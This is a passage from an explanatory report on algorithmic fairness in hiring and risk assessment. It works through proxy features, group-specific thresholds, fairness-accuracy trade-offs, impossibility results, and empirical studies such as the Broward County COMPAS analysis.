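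To see what removing such a feature does, return to the employer that wants people who do good work and stay for two years. Suppose that half of group B in every band has a long commute, that nobody in group A does, and that everyone with a long commute leaves early. (This is an exaggeration, but it keeps the sums simple.)

With commuting distance, the model gives long commuters a score of zero and everyone else the usual 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. It selects the short commuters in the top two bands. Without the distance, it can only give everyone in a band the same average score, and it selects just the top band, as in the earlier calculation.

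| | With commuting distance | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from A | 60 | 40 |
| Selected from B | 20 | 20 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 71% |

Deleting the distance improves the ratio, but it is still far below four-fifths. Group B gains no jobs, and the gap narrows only because 20 fewer people from group A are selected. Of the 20 people selected from group B, eight succeed, compared with 14 before, because the model can no longer predict who will leave.

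Even this improvement might not last, because if the records still include postcodes, the model can infer roughly who has a long commute. Prince and Schwarcz (2023) argue that removing the most intuitive proxies simply causes AI systems to use less intuitive ones. This seems most likely when the deleted feature is a strong predictor, because a substitute then reduces the model's errors the most.

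### When does a useful feature become a proxy?

Barocas and Selbst call cases like Evolv's vexing because an employer has to decide how closely a feature must track a protected group before it becomes worrying, and how relevant it must be to the job to justify using it anyway. Neither question has an obvious cutoff. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that programmers who try to remove every racial proxy have the same trouble, because the definition of a proxy is "far from obvious". Postcode, income and past arrests are common candidates.

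Removing everything that correlates with group membership is rarely an option. In the original hiring example, the bands correlate with group membership, but they are also the employer's only information about who will be a good employee. Without them, every applicant would get the same score of 0.5, because 100 of the 200 are good. The disparity would disappear, but accuracy would fall from 72% to 50%, no better than choosing at random.

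Barocas and Selbst concluded in their 2016 article that when the features that make a decision well informed are also proxies for membership in a protected group, avoiding systematic disadvantage to such groups may require lower accuracy overall. Computer scientists study the same trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

They cite as support a remark by Dwork and colleagues about a "trade-off between fairness and utility", but the remark concerns a rule under which people who are similar for the purposes of a task must have similar chances of each outcome. Dwork and colleagues' theorem, which does not involve protected groups, shows that the error this rule forces on a decision-maker can grow with the number of ways in which people differ.

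The claim is sounder than its citation. Accuracy fell in both calculations above, when the employer deleted commuting distance and when it deleted the bands. But the word "may" is important, because in the earlier example of ten strong applicants from group B with an unrecorded kind of experience, the employer could select more people from B and make fewer mistakes by recording that experience.

### Masking

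An employer can use proxies to mask deliberate discrimination. In *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas discusses Alistair Croll's scenario of a company that guesses its customers' race from the music they listen to and refuses them loans on that basis. Barocas replies that data mining is only the tool here and is not itself discriminatory, because someone's prejudice motivates both the guess and the refusal.

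Dwork and colleagues list some less obvious tactics. A firm could deliberately pick poorly qualified members of a group to give the whole group a bad track record. Or it could turn away one outstanding candidate from outside the group, so that it can cite that rejection when a rejected member of the group complains of discrimination.

Barocas and Selbst accept that masking is technically possible, and note that most public fears about big data and discrimination have been about it. But they expect accidental discrimination to be more common and easier to overlook. They also doubt that masking is worth the trouble, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from a complex and costly way of hiding it.

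The argument about cost is weaker now than it was in 2015, because an employer can download any of the models that Chen and Xiao tested and have it guess applicants' backgrounds within minutes. The argument about proof and the argument that accidents are more common do not depend on technology.

### Using the trait in training but not in decisions

If deleting race or sex from the data does not remove the disparity, a developer could use the deleted trait to correct the model. But openly using race or sex to decide whom to hire runs into legal limits, so some computer scientists have tried a compromise. During training, the algorithm uses group membership to measure the gap in selection rates and adjust the model to shrink it, but the finished model uses only the other features. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*,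 call these methods disparate learning processes and argue that they are a poor compromise.

In the hiring example, a model without access to group membership has to treat everyone in a band alike. Each group has 20 people in each of the two middle bands, so the model's decisions in those bands cannot close the gap. Group A has 20 more people in the top band, and group B has 20 more in the bottom band. The model can equalise selection rates only by selecting people from the bottom band at the same rate as people from the top band, which limits its accuracy to at most 54%. An employer that could see group membership could equalise the rates by using a different cutoff for each group and still be right 70% of the time.

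A model with more features can do better by guessing which group each person belongs to. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past hiring depended only on work experience. The women averaged about 5 years of experience and the men about 11. The women also had longer hair, which had no bearing on hiring. An ordinary model was 96% accurate but hired women at only 26% of the rate for men. A disparate learning process raised that figure to 105%, partly by rewarding long hair, and accuracy fell to 74%. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, while some long-haired men with less experience were hired.

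Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that no employer would knowingly use hair length, so they repeated the test on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme at a large US university. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated past prejudice by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The features contained little information about sex. A model trained to predict sex from them would have ranked a random man and a random woman correctly 59% of the time. Yet that was enough to cause the same problem. The fairness method switched 43 applicants in the test data from admission to rejection, including 5 women, all with features more typical of men. Many of those who gained a place were men with features more typical of women.

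Lipton and colleagues also compared this method with openly setting a different threshold for each group. On the admissions data, the ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The fairness method could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further drop in accuracy of less than one percentage point. The table below shows the results for five public datasets. Each ratio is the protected group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's. In the last column, accuracy is kept the same as the fairness method's.

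| Prediction (protected trait) | Ordinary model: ratio | Ordinary model: accuracy | Trait used only in training: ratio | Trait used only in training: accuracy | Separate thresholds: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (sex) | 31% | 85% | 29% | 85% | 53% |
| Response to marketing (marital status) | 82% | 89% | 102% | 89% | 100% |
| Credit card default (sex) | 88% | 82% | 85% | 74% | 100% |
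| Employee departure (marital status) | 65% | 87% | 69% | 86% | 100% |
| Customer departure (marital status) | 49% | 80% | 84% | 79% | 100% |

In two of the five datasets, the fairness method slightly lowered the ratio it was supposed to raise. This is partly because the method relies on an approximation, and a better one might do well on the same data. But Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for any given selection rates in the two groups, a rule that ignores group membership is at most as accurate as one that uses a separate threshold for each group to select its highest-scoring people. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, but an employer with few records of one group would have to estimate them.

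Separate thresholds also never place a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one from the same group, and an employer can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group is made worse off. Developers who use disparate learning processes may also be tempted to add features that predict group membership but are irrelevant to the job, because such features make the target easier to meet.

### What it costs to block each pathway

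These methods all treat the gap as a single quantity. Plečko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, divide it by how it arises and calculate how much accuracy is lost by removing each part. In salary prediction, for example, sex may affect salary directly or through things it influences, such as education or type of work. Some of the gap may also be what they call spurious, because the men and women in the data differ in background factors, such as age, that sex does not cause.

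Their simplest example has only a direct and an indirect path:

W = βX + noise

Y = αX + γW + noise

Here X is sex, coded 0 or 1 with equal numbers of each, W is a variable such as work experience, and Y is the outcome. The average gap in Y between the sexes is α + βγ, where α is the direct effect of sex and βγ is its effect through W.

Deleting X does not remove the direct effect, because W is correlated with X and a model fitted without X gives W extra weight to compensate. If σ² is the variance of the noise in W, the weight rises from γ to γ + αβ ÷ (β² + 4σ²). With α = γ = σ = 1 and β = 2, the true gap is 3, and deleting X and refitting reduces the predicted gap only to 2.5. Plečko and Bareinboim instead keep the weight on W at γ, which reduces the gap to 2 and removes the direct effect. The algorithm needs X during training to estimate γ correctly.

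Closing the rest of the gap reduces accuracy more, because in this simple model it requires dropping W altogether, and W also helps to predict differences between people of the same sex.

For real data, Plečko and Bareinboim train a neural network for every combination of blocked paths. They record how much the error and the gap change each time they block another path, and average over the possible orders. They tried this on salaries from 2018 US census data, measured on a logarithmic scale, where a gap of 0.2 is roughly 20%. Blocking the direct path reduced the gap by about 0.20 and added only 0.01 to the typical error. Blocking the indirect path reduced the gap by about 0.15 and added 0.06 to 0.07 to the error. Blocking the spurious path widened the gap by about 0.06 and added 0.02 to 0.03 to the error.

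Blocking the direct path reduced the gap roughly ten times as much per unit of added error as blocking the indirect path. Plečko and Bareinboim also analysed the COMPAS data and a dataset on credit card defaults, and concluded that fairness and accuracy are "almost always in tension" when one looks at causal paths. Their estimates depend on a correct causal diagram, with no hidden factors that affect both the features and the outcome, and the data alone cannot confirm this.

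Whether a path is fair does not depend on how much accuracy is lost by blocking it. In the census example, the indirect path includes education as well as marital and family status. Many people would accept a salary gap that comes from education but object to one that comes from having children. The method can measure the accuracy lost by blocking each one separately, but the employer has to decide which to block.

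## Why can making a classifier fairer make it less accurate?

Narrowing the gap between groups reduced accuracy in many of the examples so far. The general reason is that a fairness constraint requires some gap between groups to stay below a limit, which leaves the employer fewer models to choose from. If the constraint excludes the most accurate model, none of the remaining models can beat its accuracy on the same data.

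### The cost of changing a decision

The most accurate rule, as before, selects everyone whose probability p of being a good employee is at least one half. Selecting an applicant is right with probability p and rejecting them is right with probability 1 − p, so an employer that departs from the rule for one applicant loses, on average,

|2p − 1|

correct decisions. Rejecting someone with a 0.6 chance costs 0.2 of a correct decision, and so does selecting someone with a 0.4 chance. Selecting someone with a 0.2 chance costs 0.6.

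In the running example, the most accurate model selects 60 people from group A and 40 from group B. To select 60 from each, the employer has to add the 20 people from B for whom selection has a 0.4 chance of being correct. Rejecting them has a 0.6 chance of being correct, so selecting them reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 20 × 0.2 = 4. Across the 200 applicants, accuracy falls from 72% to 70%.

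The employer could also reach demographic parity by selecting only 40 from each group, rejecting the 20 people from A who have a 0.6 chance. Accuracy is again 70%, as it is when the employer selects 50 from each group. But the applicants would hardly see these options as equivalent. Selecting 60 from each group gives B 20 more jobs and takes none from A, while selecting 40 takes 20 jobs from A and gives B none.

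Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, trace how the lowest achievable error rises as the fairness requirement gets stricter. The error can't fall, because every model that meets a strict requirement also meets a looser one. They stress that this trade-off comes from the problem, not the training method. A better method can bring an employer closer to the best achievable combinations of fairness and accuracy, called the Pareto frontier, but not beyond them.

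A fairness constraint doesn't reduce accuracy if the most accurate model already satisfies it. Otherwise, the first steps towards fairness tend to reduce accuracy least, because the employer can start with the applicants closest to the threshold. Rejecting someone with a 0.51 chance of being qualified lowers the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.02, while rejecting someone with a 0.9 chance lowers it by 0.8. Menon and Williamson prove that each further equal reduction in the difference between groups' selection rates lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Their proof doesn't cover the ratio of selection rates, which the four-fifths rule uses.

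### Why the best fair rule has two thresholds

Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out what the best rule looks like under several fairness constraints. Their argument about pretrial detention also applies to hiring. Let c be the cost of filling a post, measured so that one good hire is worth 1. Selecting an applicant with probability p then brings an expected benefit of p − c. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule selects everyone with p ≥ c, whatever their group. (Setting c to one half gives the most accurate rule.)

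Under demographic parity, the best rule selects everyone in group A with p ≥ t_A and everyone in group B with p ≥ t_B, where the two thresholds generally differ. This is because demographic parity requires only that the employer select the same share of each group. For any given share, the employer does best by selecting the highest-scoring people in each group, which amounts to setting a threshold for each group. It then only has to find the best share.

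The theorem also holds when the constraint is equal false positive rates, though the proof is less obvious. Suppose the employer in the running example selects ten people who each have a 0.4 chance of being a good hire, and rejects 15 people from the same group who each have a 0.6 chance. The ten include, on average, six bad hires and four good ones. If the employer selected the 15 instead, it would still expect six bad hires (15 × 0.4), but nine good ones. The false positive rate would stay the same and the employer would gain five good hires. Any rule that doesn't use a threshold within each group can be improved in this way, so the best rule must use one.

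Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that the probabilities are spread smoothly between 0 and 1. The running example has only four bands, so a threshold can fall exactly on one of them. The employer then has to choose randomly among the people in that band.

A weaker constraint requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike on factors the decision-maker regards as legitimate. Its effect depends heavily on which factors are chosen. If an employer counts every feature as legitimate, the constraint has no effect, because the ordinary model already treats applicants with the same features alike.

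### Calculating the thresholds

Sharma and colleagues give formulas for the two thresholds. Let λ be the number of percentage points of accuracy that the employer would give up to narrow the gap by one percentage point. Let π_A and π_B be each group's share of all applicants, and let A be the group with the higher selection rate. For demographic parity, the thresholds are

t_A = 1/2 + λ / (2π_A)

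t_B = 1/2 − λ / (2π_B)

The formulas come from comparing how selecting one more person affects accuracy with how it affects the gap. With N applicants, selecting someone from A changes accuracy by (2p − 1)/N and widens the gap by 1/(Nπ_A). This is worthwhile if 2p − 1 is at least λ/π_A, which rearranges to the first formula. Selecting someone from B narrows the gap, so the sign of the λ term changes.

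In the example, each group makes up half of the applicants, so the thresholds are 1/2 + λ and 1/2 − λ. The employer's selections don't change until λ reaches 0.1. The thresholds are then 0.6 and 0.4, and the employer is indifferent about A's 0.6 band and B's 0.4 band. This is why selecting 40, 50 or 60 from each group gives the same accuracy. The value of λ matches the earlier result, where the employer gives up 2 points of accuracy to close a gap of 20 points, or 0.1 points of accuracy for each point of the gap.

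When one group is much smaller, its threshold moves further. If B made up a fifth of the applicants, its threshold would fall four times as far as A's would rise, because each person selected from a small group has a larger effect on that group's selection rate.

For equal opportunity, where the gap is between true positive rates, the thresholds are

t_A = 1 / (2 − λ/π_1A)

t_B = 1 / (2 + λ/π_1B)

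Here π_1A is the share of all applicants who are in group A and would be good employees, and π_1B is the same for B. In the example, they are 56/200 = 0.28 and 44/200 = 0.22. A's threshold rises to 0.6 when λ reaches about 0.093. B's threshold is then 0.41, so the employer still rejects B's 0.4 band.

If the number of jobs can vary, the most accurate way to achieve equal opportunity is to reject about 14 more people from group A and select nobody new from group B. This lowers A's true positive rate from 79% to B's 64%, and accuracy falls to 70.6%. An employer that adopted equal opportunity to help good applicants from B would also have to require that B's true positive rate rise. Raising it to A's original 79% would mean selecting about 16 more people from B, and accuracy would be 70.4%, only 0.2 percentage points lower.

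Using a different threshold for each group also holds their members to different standards. Under demographic parity, an employer with finely graded scores might reject someone from group A with a 0.55 chance and hire someone from group B with a 0.45 chance.

An employer that cannot see group membership has to guess it. Menon and Williamson show that the best rule then adjusts the threshold for each applicant according to how likely that applicant is to belong to the favored group. Let g be the probability that someone with a given set of features belongs to A. When the groups are the same size, the threshold for demographic parity is

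1/2 + λ(2g − 1)

In the example, the two middle bands contain equal numbers from A and B, so g is one half and the threshold there stays at 0.5. In the top band, g is two thirds, and the threshold reaches 0.8 only when λ is 0.9, nine times the value the employer needed when it could see group membership. This is why accuracy fell as low as 54% in the earlier calculation.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends these results to cases with more than one protected trait, where the best classifier still adjusts the threshold for each person. It also shows how to build the adjustments into training by making the penalty for a mistake depend on the person the model is classifying.

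### When the number of jobs is fixed

Employers often have a set number of jobs to fill. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that their theorem still applies in this case, because each number of people selected corresponds to some value of the cost c.

Suppose the employer in the example has exactly 100 posts. Without a constraint, it hires 60 people from A and 40 from B, and 72 of the 100 turn out to be good. To hire more people from B, it has to replace people from A who have a 0.6 chance of being good with people from B who have a 0.4 chance. Each replacement lowers the expected number of good hires by 0.2.

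| Rule | Hired from A | Hired from B | Good hires | Ratio of selection rates | Good applicants hired, A | Good applicants hired, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 60 | 40 | 72 | 0.67 | 79% | 64% |
| Four-fifths rule | 55 | 45 | 71 | 0.82 | 73% | 68% |
| Equal opportunity | 52.5 | 47.5 | 70.5 | 0.91 | 70% | 70% |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 70 | 1.00 | 68% | 73% |

(The fractions are averages over many rounds of hiring.)

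An employer that meets the four-fifths rule loses one good hire in 72, and with an even split it loses two. The losses are small because the people it turns away and those it hires instead have similar chances of being good hires. If the people from A just above the threshold had a 0.9 chance and those from B just below it had a 0.1 chance, the employer would lose eight good hires with an even split instead of two.

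The number of good hires lost to demographic parity also depends on how many jobs there are. With 120 jobs, the employer would hire everyone in the top two bands and then choose 20 of the 40 people who have a 0.4 chance. If it chose the 20 from group B, it would hire 60 people from each group and still have 80 good hires, the most it could get. Demographic parity also loses no good hires with 80 jobs. This is partly because there are only four bands, and finely graded scores would produce few ties. But an employer whose model cannot distinguish between many of its applicants can use those ties to narrow the gap without losing good hires.

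### A limit for demographic parity

A better model would not remove the trade-off for demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

error rate of A + error rate of B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

The bound comes from research on transforming features so that a model cannot infer anyone's group from them, but it applies to every other method too.

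If an employer selects 50 people from a group that contains 56 good applicants, it must reject at least six good ones. If it selects 50 from a group that contains 44, at least six of its hires must be bad. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same selection rate, s. If their base rates are p_A and p_B, their error rates therefore add up to at least |p_A − s| + |p_B − s|, which is at least |p_A − p_B| for any s.

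In the example, the base rates are 0.56 and 0.44, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.12, and at least one group must have an error rate of 6% or more. Even an employer that knew who would be a good employee would have to make 12 wrong decisions among the 200 applicants, so its accuracy could not exceed 94%. It could reject 12 good people from A, hire 12 bad ones from B, or do some of each.

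The bound applies to total error, not to the increase caused by the constraint. The error rates of the employer's actual model add up to 0.56 before any constraint, so the bound is easy to satisfy. Demographic parity raises the sum to 0.60.

Demographic parity lowers accuracy by 2 points with the actual model, but by 6 points with perfect information. The loss is larger with better information because there are fewer doubtful cases. The employer with the actual model changes 20 decisions, each of which adds 0.2 expected errors, while the employer with perfect information changes 12 decisions and knows that each change is an error. The employer would still much prefer perfect information, since it gives 94% accuracy instead of 70%.

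A looser fairness constraint can reduce accuracy much less than a strict one. An employer with perfect information narrowly fails the four-fifths rule, and could pass it by selecting one more person from B, which would mean making one wrong decision.

Zhao and Gordon also point out that the bound weights both groups equally, regardless of size. If B made up 10% of the applicants, an employer with perfect information could select 56% of each group and make mistakes only in B. Its error rate would be 12% for B but only 1.2% overall, so overall accuracy can hide most of a constraint's effect on a small group.

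### Why equal opportunity depends on uncertainty

A perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity, but employers do not have perfect predictors. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2023) show in *On the incompatibility of accuracy and equal opportunity* that when outcomes are uncertain, the most accurate classifier may not satisfy equal opportunity. In some cases, the most accurate classifier that does satisfy it makes the same decision about every applicant, regardless of their features.

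One of their examples has two groups and a single yes-or-no feature. Scaled to 160 job applicants, it looks like this:

| | Applicants | Chance of being a good employee | Good employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, without the feature | 60 | 0.45 | 27 |
| First group, with the feature | 20 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Second group, without the feature | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Second group, with the feature | 40 | 0.80 | 32 |

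The most accurate rule rejects the 60 people with a 0.45 chance and selects everyone else. It classifies 110 of the 160 people correctly, or 69%. But it selects only 15 of the 42 good applicants in the first group, compared with all 62 in the second.

Selecting the 60 people as well equalises those rates with the smallest loss of accuracy. Each of these selections reduces the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.1, whereas each rejection from the second group would reduce it by at least 0.5. The employer then hires everybody, which it could do without reading any applications, and makes the right decision for 104 of the 160, or 65%.

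Accuracy falls by less than four points in this example, and it reaches the level of a useless model mainly because the best model was barely better than that to begin with. Pinzón and colleagues also show that this extreme cannot occur if each group contains some people whose chances are above one half and some whose chances are below it. The running example meets that condition, as would many employers' data. The table above does not meet it, because everyone in the second group has a chance well above one half.

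To show how the problem could arise with real records, Pinzón and colleagues altered Adult, a widely used dataset for predicting income from census data. They reduced it to six columns with two possible values each, and randomly lowered the rate of positive outcomes by 30% for both men and women. The most accurate rule that satisfied equal opportunity then gave everyone a negative prediction. Because they made these changes to produce the problem, the test isn't evidence that it is common. But an employer might make similar changes, such as simplifying its records or predicting a rarer outcome. Pinzón and colleagues expect that the extreme case won't occur in real datasets whose features contain enough information about the outcome.

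In these examples, then, perfect information makes demographic parity more costly but makes equal opportunity free.

### Equal base rates are not enough

The trade-off usually remains even when the groups have the same base rate, which makes Zhao and Gordon's lower bound zero. This is because the effect of a threshold also depends on how the probabilities are spread. Corbett-Davies and colleagues demonstrate this with two simulated populations that have the same average risk. One has more people at the high end, so under a single threshold more of its members are detained and its false positive rate is higher.

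The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose two new groups of 100 applicants each contain 50 good employees. In the first, 50 people have a 0.8 chance of being good employees and 50 have a 0.2 chance. In the second, 75 people have a 0.6 chance and 25 have a 0.2 chance. A threshold of 0.5 selects 50 people from the first group and 75 from the second, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.67, as in the original example. The true positive rates also differ, at 80% and 90%.

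Rejecting 25 of the people with a 0.6 chance achieves demographic parity here with the smallest loss of accuracy. Accuracy falls from 72.5% to 70%, a slightly larger loss than in the original example, where the base rates differed by 12 points.

The threshold can affect which group benefits. If the employer raised the threshold to 0.7, it would select 50 people from the first group and nobody from the second. A group whose members are hard to tell apart does well when the employer accepts average candidates, but badly when it accepts only those who look outstanding.

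*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) uses this dependence on spread to argue against judging a model by its error rates. A difference in error rates between groups is better evidence about the shapes of the risk distributions than about the quality of the decisions. This is a good reason not to treat unequal error rates as proof of a badly made model. It is less persuasive as a defence of the model, because the spread of the scores may only reflect how coarsely the employer's records describe one group.

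### Conflicts between definitions of fairness

An employer willing to give up some accuracy still has to decide which definition of fairness to satisfy. In the table of 100 posts, the even split achieves demographic parity but reverses the gap in true positive rates. Good applicants from B now have a 73% chance of getting a job, compared with 68% for those from A.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that three conditions on the scores given to two groups can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The first is calibration, in the strict sense that each score matches the actual rate of positive outcomes in both groups. The second is that people who have the positive outcome receive the same average score in both groups. The third is the same for people who don't have the positive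 outcome.

A little algebra shows why. Let x be the average score of a group's good applicants and y the average score of the rest. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the whole group must equal its base rate, p:

px + (1 − p)y = p

If both groups have the same x and y, this equation has to hold for two different values of p. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

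In the running example, good applicants have an average score of 0.66 in group A and 0.56 in group B. For the other applicants, the averages are 0.44 and 0.34. Because the scores are calibrated, both pairs of averages could be equal only if prediction were perfect or the groups had equal base rates.

Chouldechova reached a similar conclusion about decisions, using the earlier equation linking base rates, PPV and error rates. Unlike the trade-off with accuracy, these conflicts remain even if an employer accepts a less accurate model. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers every way of assigning scores, however inaccurate. They also prove that even approximately meeting the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

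If base rates are equal, the three conditions are compatible, but perhaps only in a trivial way. The employer can always satisfy all three by giving everyone the shared base rate as their score, which doesn't help it choose whom to hire.

### What the argument assumes

The mathematics is sound, but whether an employer really faces this trade-off depends on several assumptions.

All the accuracy figures above compare decisions with recorded outcomes, so they are reliable only if those labels are correct. If managers have underrated good employees from group B, a model that seems to lose accuracy under a fairness constraint may be making better decisions.

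This tradeoff also depends on the features staying the same. The best achievable accuracy depends on which features are available, so an employer that records something new about its applicants may be able to improve both fairness and accuracy.

The argument also assumes that the employer knows each applicant's true probability, but in practice the employer has to estimate it from a limited number of records. Pinzón and colleagues simulate a case where this reverses the expected result. They fitted one classifier to a sample for maximum accuracy and another for maximum accuracy subject to equal opportunity. When they evaluated both on the true distribution, the constrained classifier was more accurate and the unconstrained one was fairer. On average across 100 samples of 2,500 records each, the unconstrained classifier was more accurate and the constrained one was fairer, as expected. An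 employer with few records could therefore see accuracy rise after adding a constraint, but that would not show that the underlying population has no trade-off.

Finally, the argument assumes that the goal is to maximise accuracy, although many employers mind one kind of mistake more than the other. This assumption is easy to relax. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives the best rules under demographic parity when the two kinds of mistake are weighted differently. A constraint that the best unconstrained rule already satisfies still does not increase the weighted error.

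Effects that accuracy doesn't measure are harder to account for. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the quantity they maximise "immediate utility" because it excludes the long-term and systemic effects of decisions. When the employer with 100 posts moves to an even split, it makes two fewer good hires, which lowers accuracy from 72% to 70%. It also gives ten jobs to people from group B instead of people from group A, but accuracy doesn't measure the value of that change.

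## How much accuracy is lost in practice?

Researchers have reported results ranging from no measurable loss of accuracy to a 9% rise in violent crime. The results differ partly because the studies counted different kinds of mistakes, enforced different definitions of fairness and selected very different shares of people.

### Detaining defendants in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested their theorem about group thresholds on the Broward County data that ProPublica had collected. They analyzed records for 3,377 black and white defendants, and counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own risk model without race and set it to detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk.

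With a single threshold, the model detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The researchers then looked for the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime while meeting one fairness definition exactly and still detaining 30% of defendants overall.

| Requirement | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would have released |
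|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The 9% is a relative increase in one kind of mistake, releasing someone who goes on to reoffend. The equivalent mistake in hiring is turning away a good applicant. In the running example with 100 posts, the employer turns away 28 good applicants under a single threshold and 30 with an even split between the groups, a 7% increase. The share of hires who turn out well falls only from 72% to 70%, so the same change can be accurately described as a 7% loss or a loss of two percentage points.

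### Choosing a few people to help

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) were much more optimistic in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes that can help only a fixed number of people or places. Three came from their work with government agencies, and for the fourth they used public data from a crowdfunding site for schools.

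| What the model predicts | Number selected | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to jail (Johnson County, Kansas) | 500 people | 12% | White and non-white |
| Serious housing violation (San Jose, California) | 500 properties | 43% | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Dropping out of school (El Salvador) | 10,000 students | 25% | Students old for their grade and others |
| School project failing to get funded (United States) | 1,000 projects | 24% | Schools with more and less poverty |

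Fairness here meant equal opportunity, that is, an equal chance of help for those who need it. The ordinary models fell far short of this. In the Kansas programme, the true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people, and in El Salvador the disparity was as large as 250%.

Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group using one period's data, then tested the thresholds on a later period. The disparities shrank substantially. Precision, the share of those selected who had the predicted outcome, changed by less than one percentage point in all four programmes, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This suggests that any loss was small, though five to ten test periods per programme are too few to rule one out.

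### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies fixed the number of people selected, but they selected different shares, which might explain the difference in their results. Broward County's rule detained 30% of defendants, while the programme in El Salvador could reach 10,000 of about 300,000 students, or 3%. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that when places are scarce, many people just above and just below the threshold have the predicted outcome, so equalising true positive rates takes only a small shift in the threshold and mostly swaps one correct choice for another.

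They present this as a hypothesis, and their test gives it only limited support, because precision in the Kansas programme held up at every list size they tried, including longer lists. They also expect larger losses where the features predict the outcome much better for one group than for another.

The two studies also used different definitions of fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues equalised detention rates or false positive rates, while Rodolfa and colleagues equalised true positive rates. Neither team tried the other's definition. In the running example with 100 posts, demographic parity leads to two fewer good hires, and equal opportunity leads to 1.5 fewer.

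The choice of measure matters even more, because a programme as small as El Salvador's can hardly do badly on the measure used for Broward County. In El Salvador, about 75,000 of the 300,000 students would drop out, and a model with twice the precision of random selection would find about 5,000 of them. If precision fell by a full percentage point, the programme would find 100 fewer, and the number it missed would rise from 70,000 to 70,100, or by 0.14%. Even cancelling the programme would raise that number by only 7%, less than the 9% in Broward County.

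An employer with hundreds of applicants for each post is more like the El Salvador case, while one that uses a model as a first screen and lets through a third of applicants is closer to Broward County. Neither study used hiring data, so the comparison is rough.

### The COMPAS data again, in 2026

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) compares several methods on a version of the COMPAS data with 11,750 records. The equalized-odds gap below is the difference between the groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. All gaps are in percentage points.

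| Method | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 68.1% | 24.2 | 17.1 |
| Fairness constraint, race known | 67.4% | 15.4 | 12.2 |
| Lin and Booth's method, race inferred | 67.8% | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| Extra weight on people the model predicts badly | 67.2% | 19.7 | 28.6 |
| Features related to race removed | 59.5% | 20.5 | 18.5 |

The constraint with known race lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and closed about a third of the equalized-odds gap. That loss looks much smaller than the one in Broward County, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues closed their gaps completely. The first steps towards fairness usually reduce accuracy the least, so tripling the loss from closing a third of a gap is likely to underestimate the loss from closing all of it.

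Whether the reweighting method succeeded depends on the definition of fairness. It narrowed the equalized-odds gap but widened the demographic parity gap from 17.1 to 28.6 points. Removing the features related to race was by far the worst option, lowering accuracy by 8.6 points without narrowing the demographic parity gap.

On the Adult census data, the constraint with known sex reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 84.5%. The demographic parity gap fell from 8.9 to 5.8 points, while the equalized-odds gap fell only slightly, from 4.6 to 4.0 points.

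Losses this small are hard to separate from differences in how researchers set up their models. Lin and Booth list the published results for a method called FairRF alongside their own replication of it. The two sets of results differ in accuracy by 1.5 points on COMPAS and 1.4 on Adult, which is more than the accuracy lost to the constraint on either dataset.

### Do specialised methods lose less?

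The simplest way to meet a fairness constraint is to train the most accurate model possible and then set a threshold for each group. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on more elaborate methods, which alter the training data or build the constraint into training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether these methods do any better, using 11,000 models and six datasets. Five of the datasets came from a large US census survey and had 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each.

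They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to thresholds in two ways. Researchers often required thresholds to equalise error rates exactly while allowing the other method to leave a gap, and they often gave the other method a better underlying model. If a fairness method reaches 80% accuracy and thresholds on a different model reach 79%, the difference may come from the better scores of the first method's underlying model.

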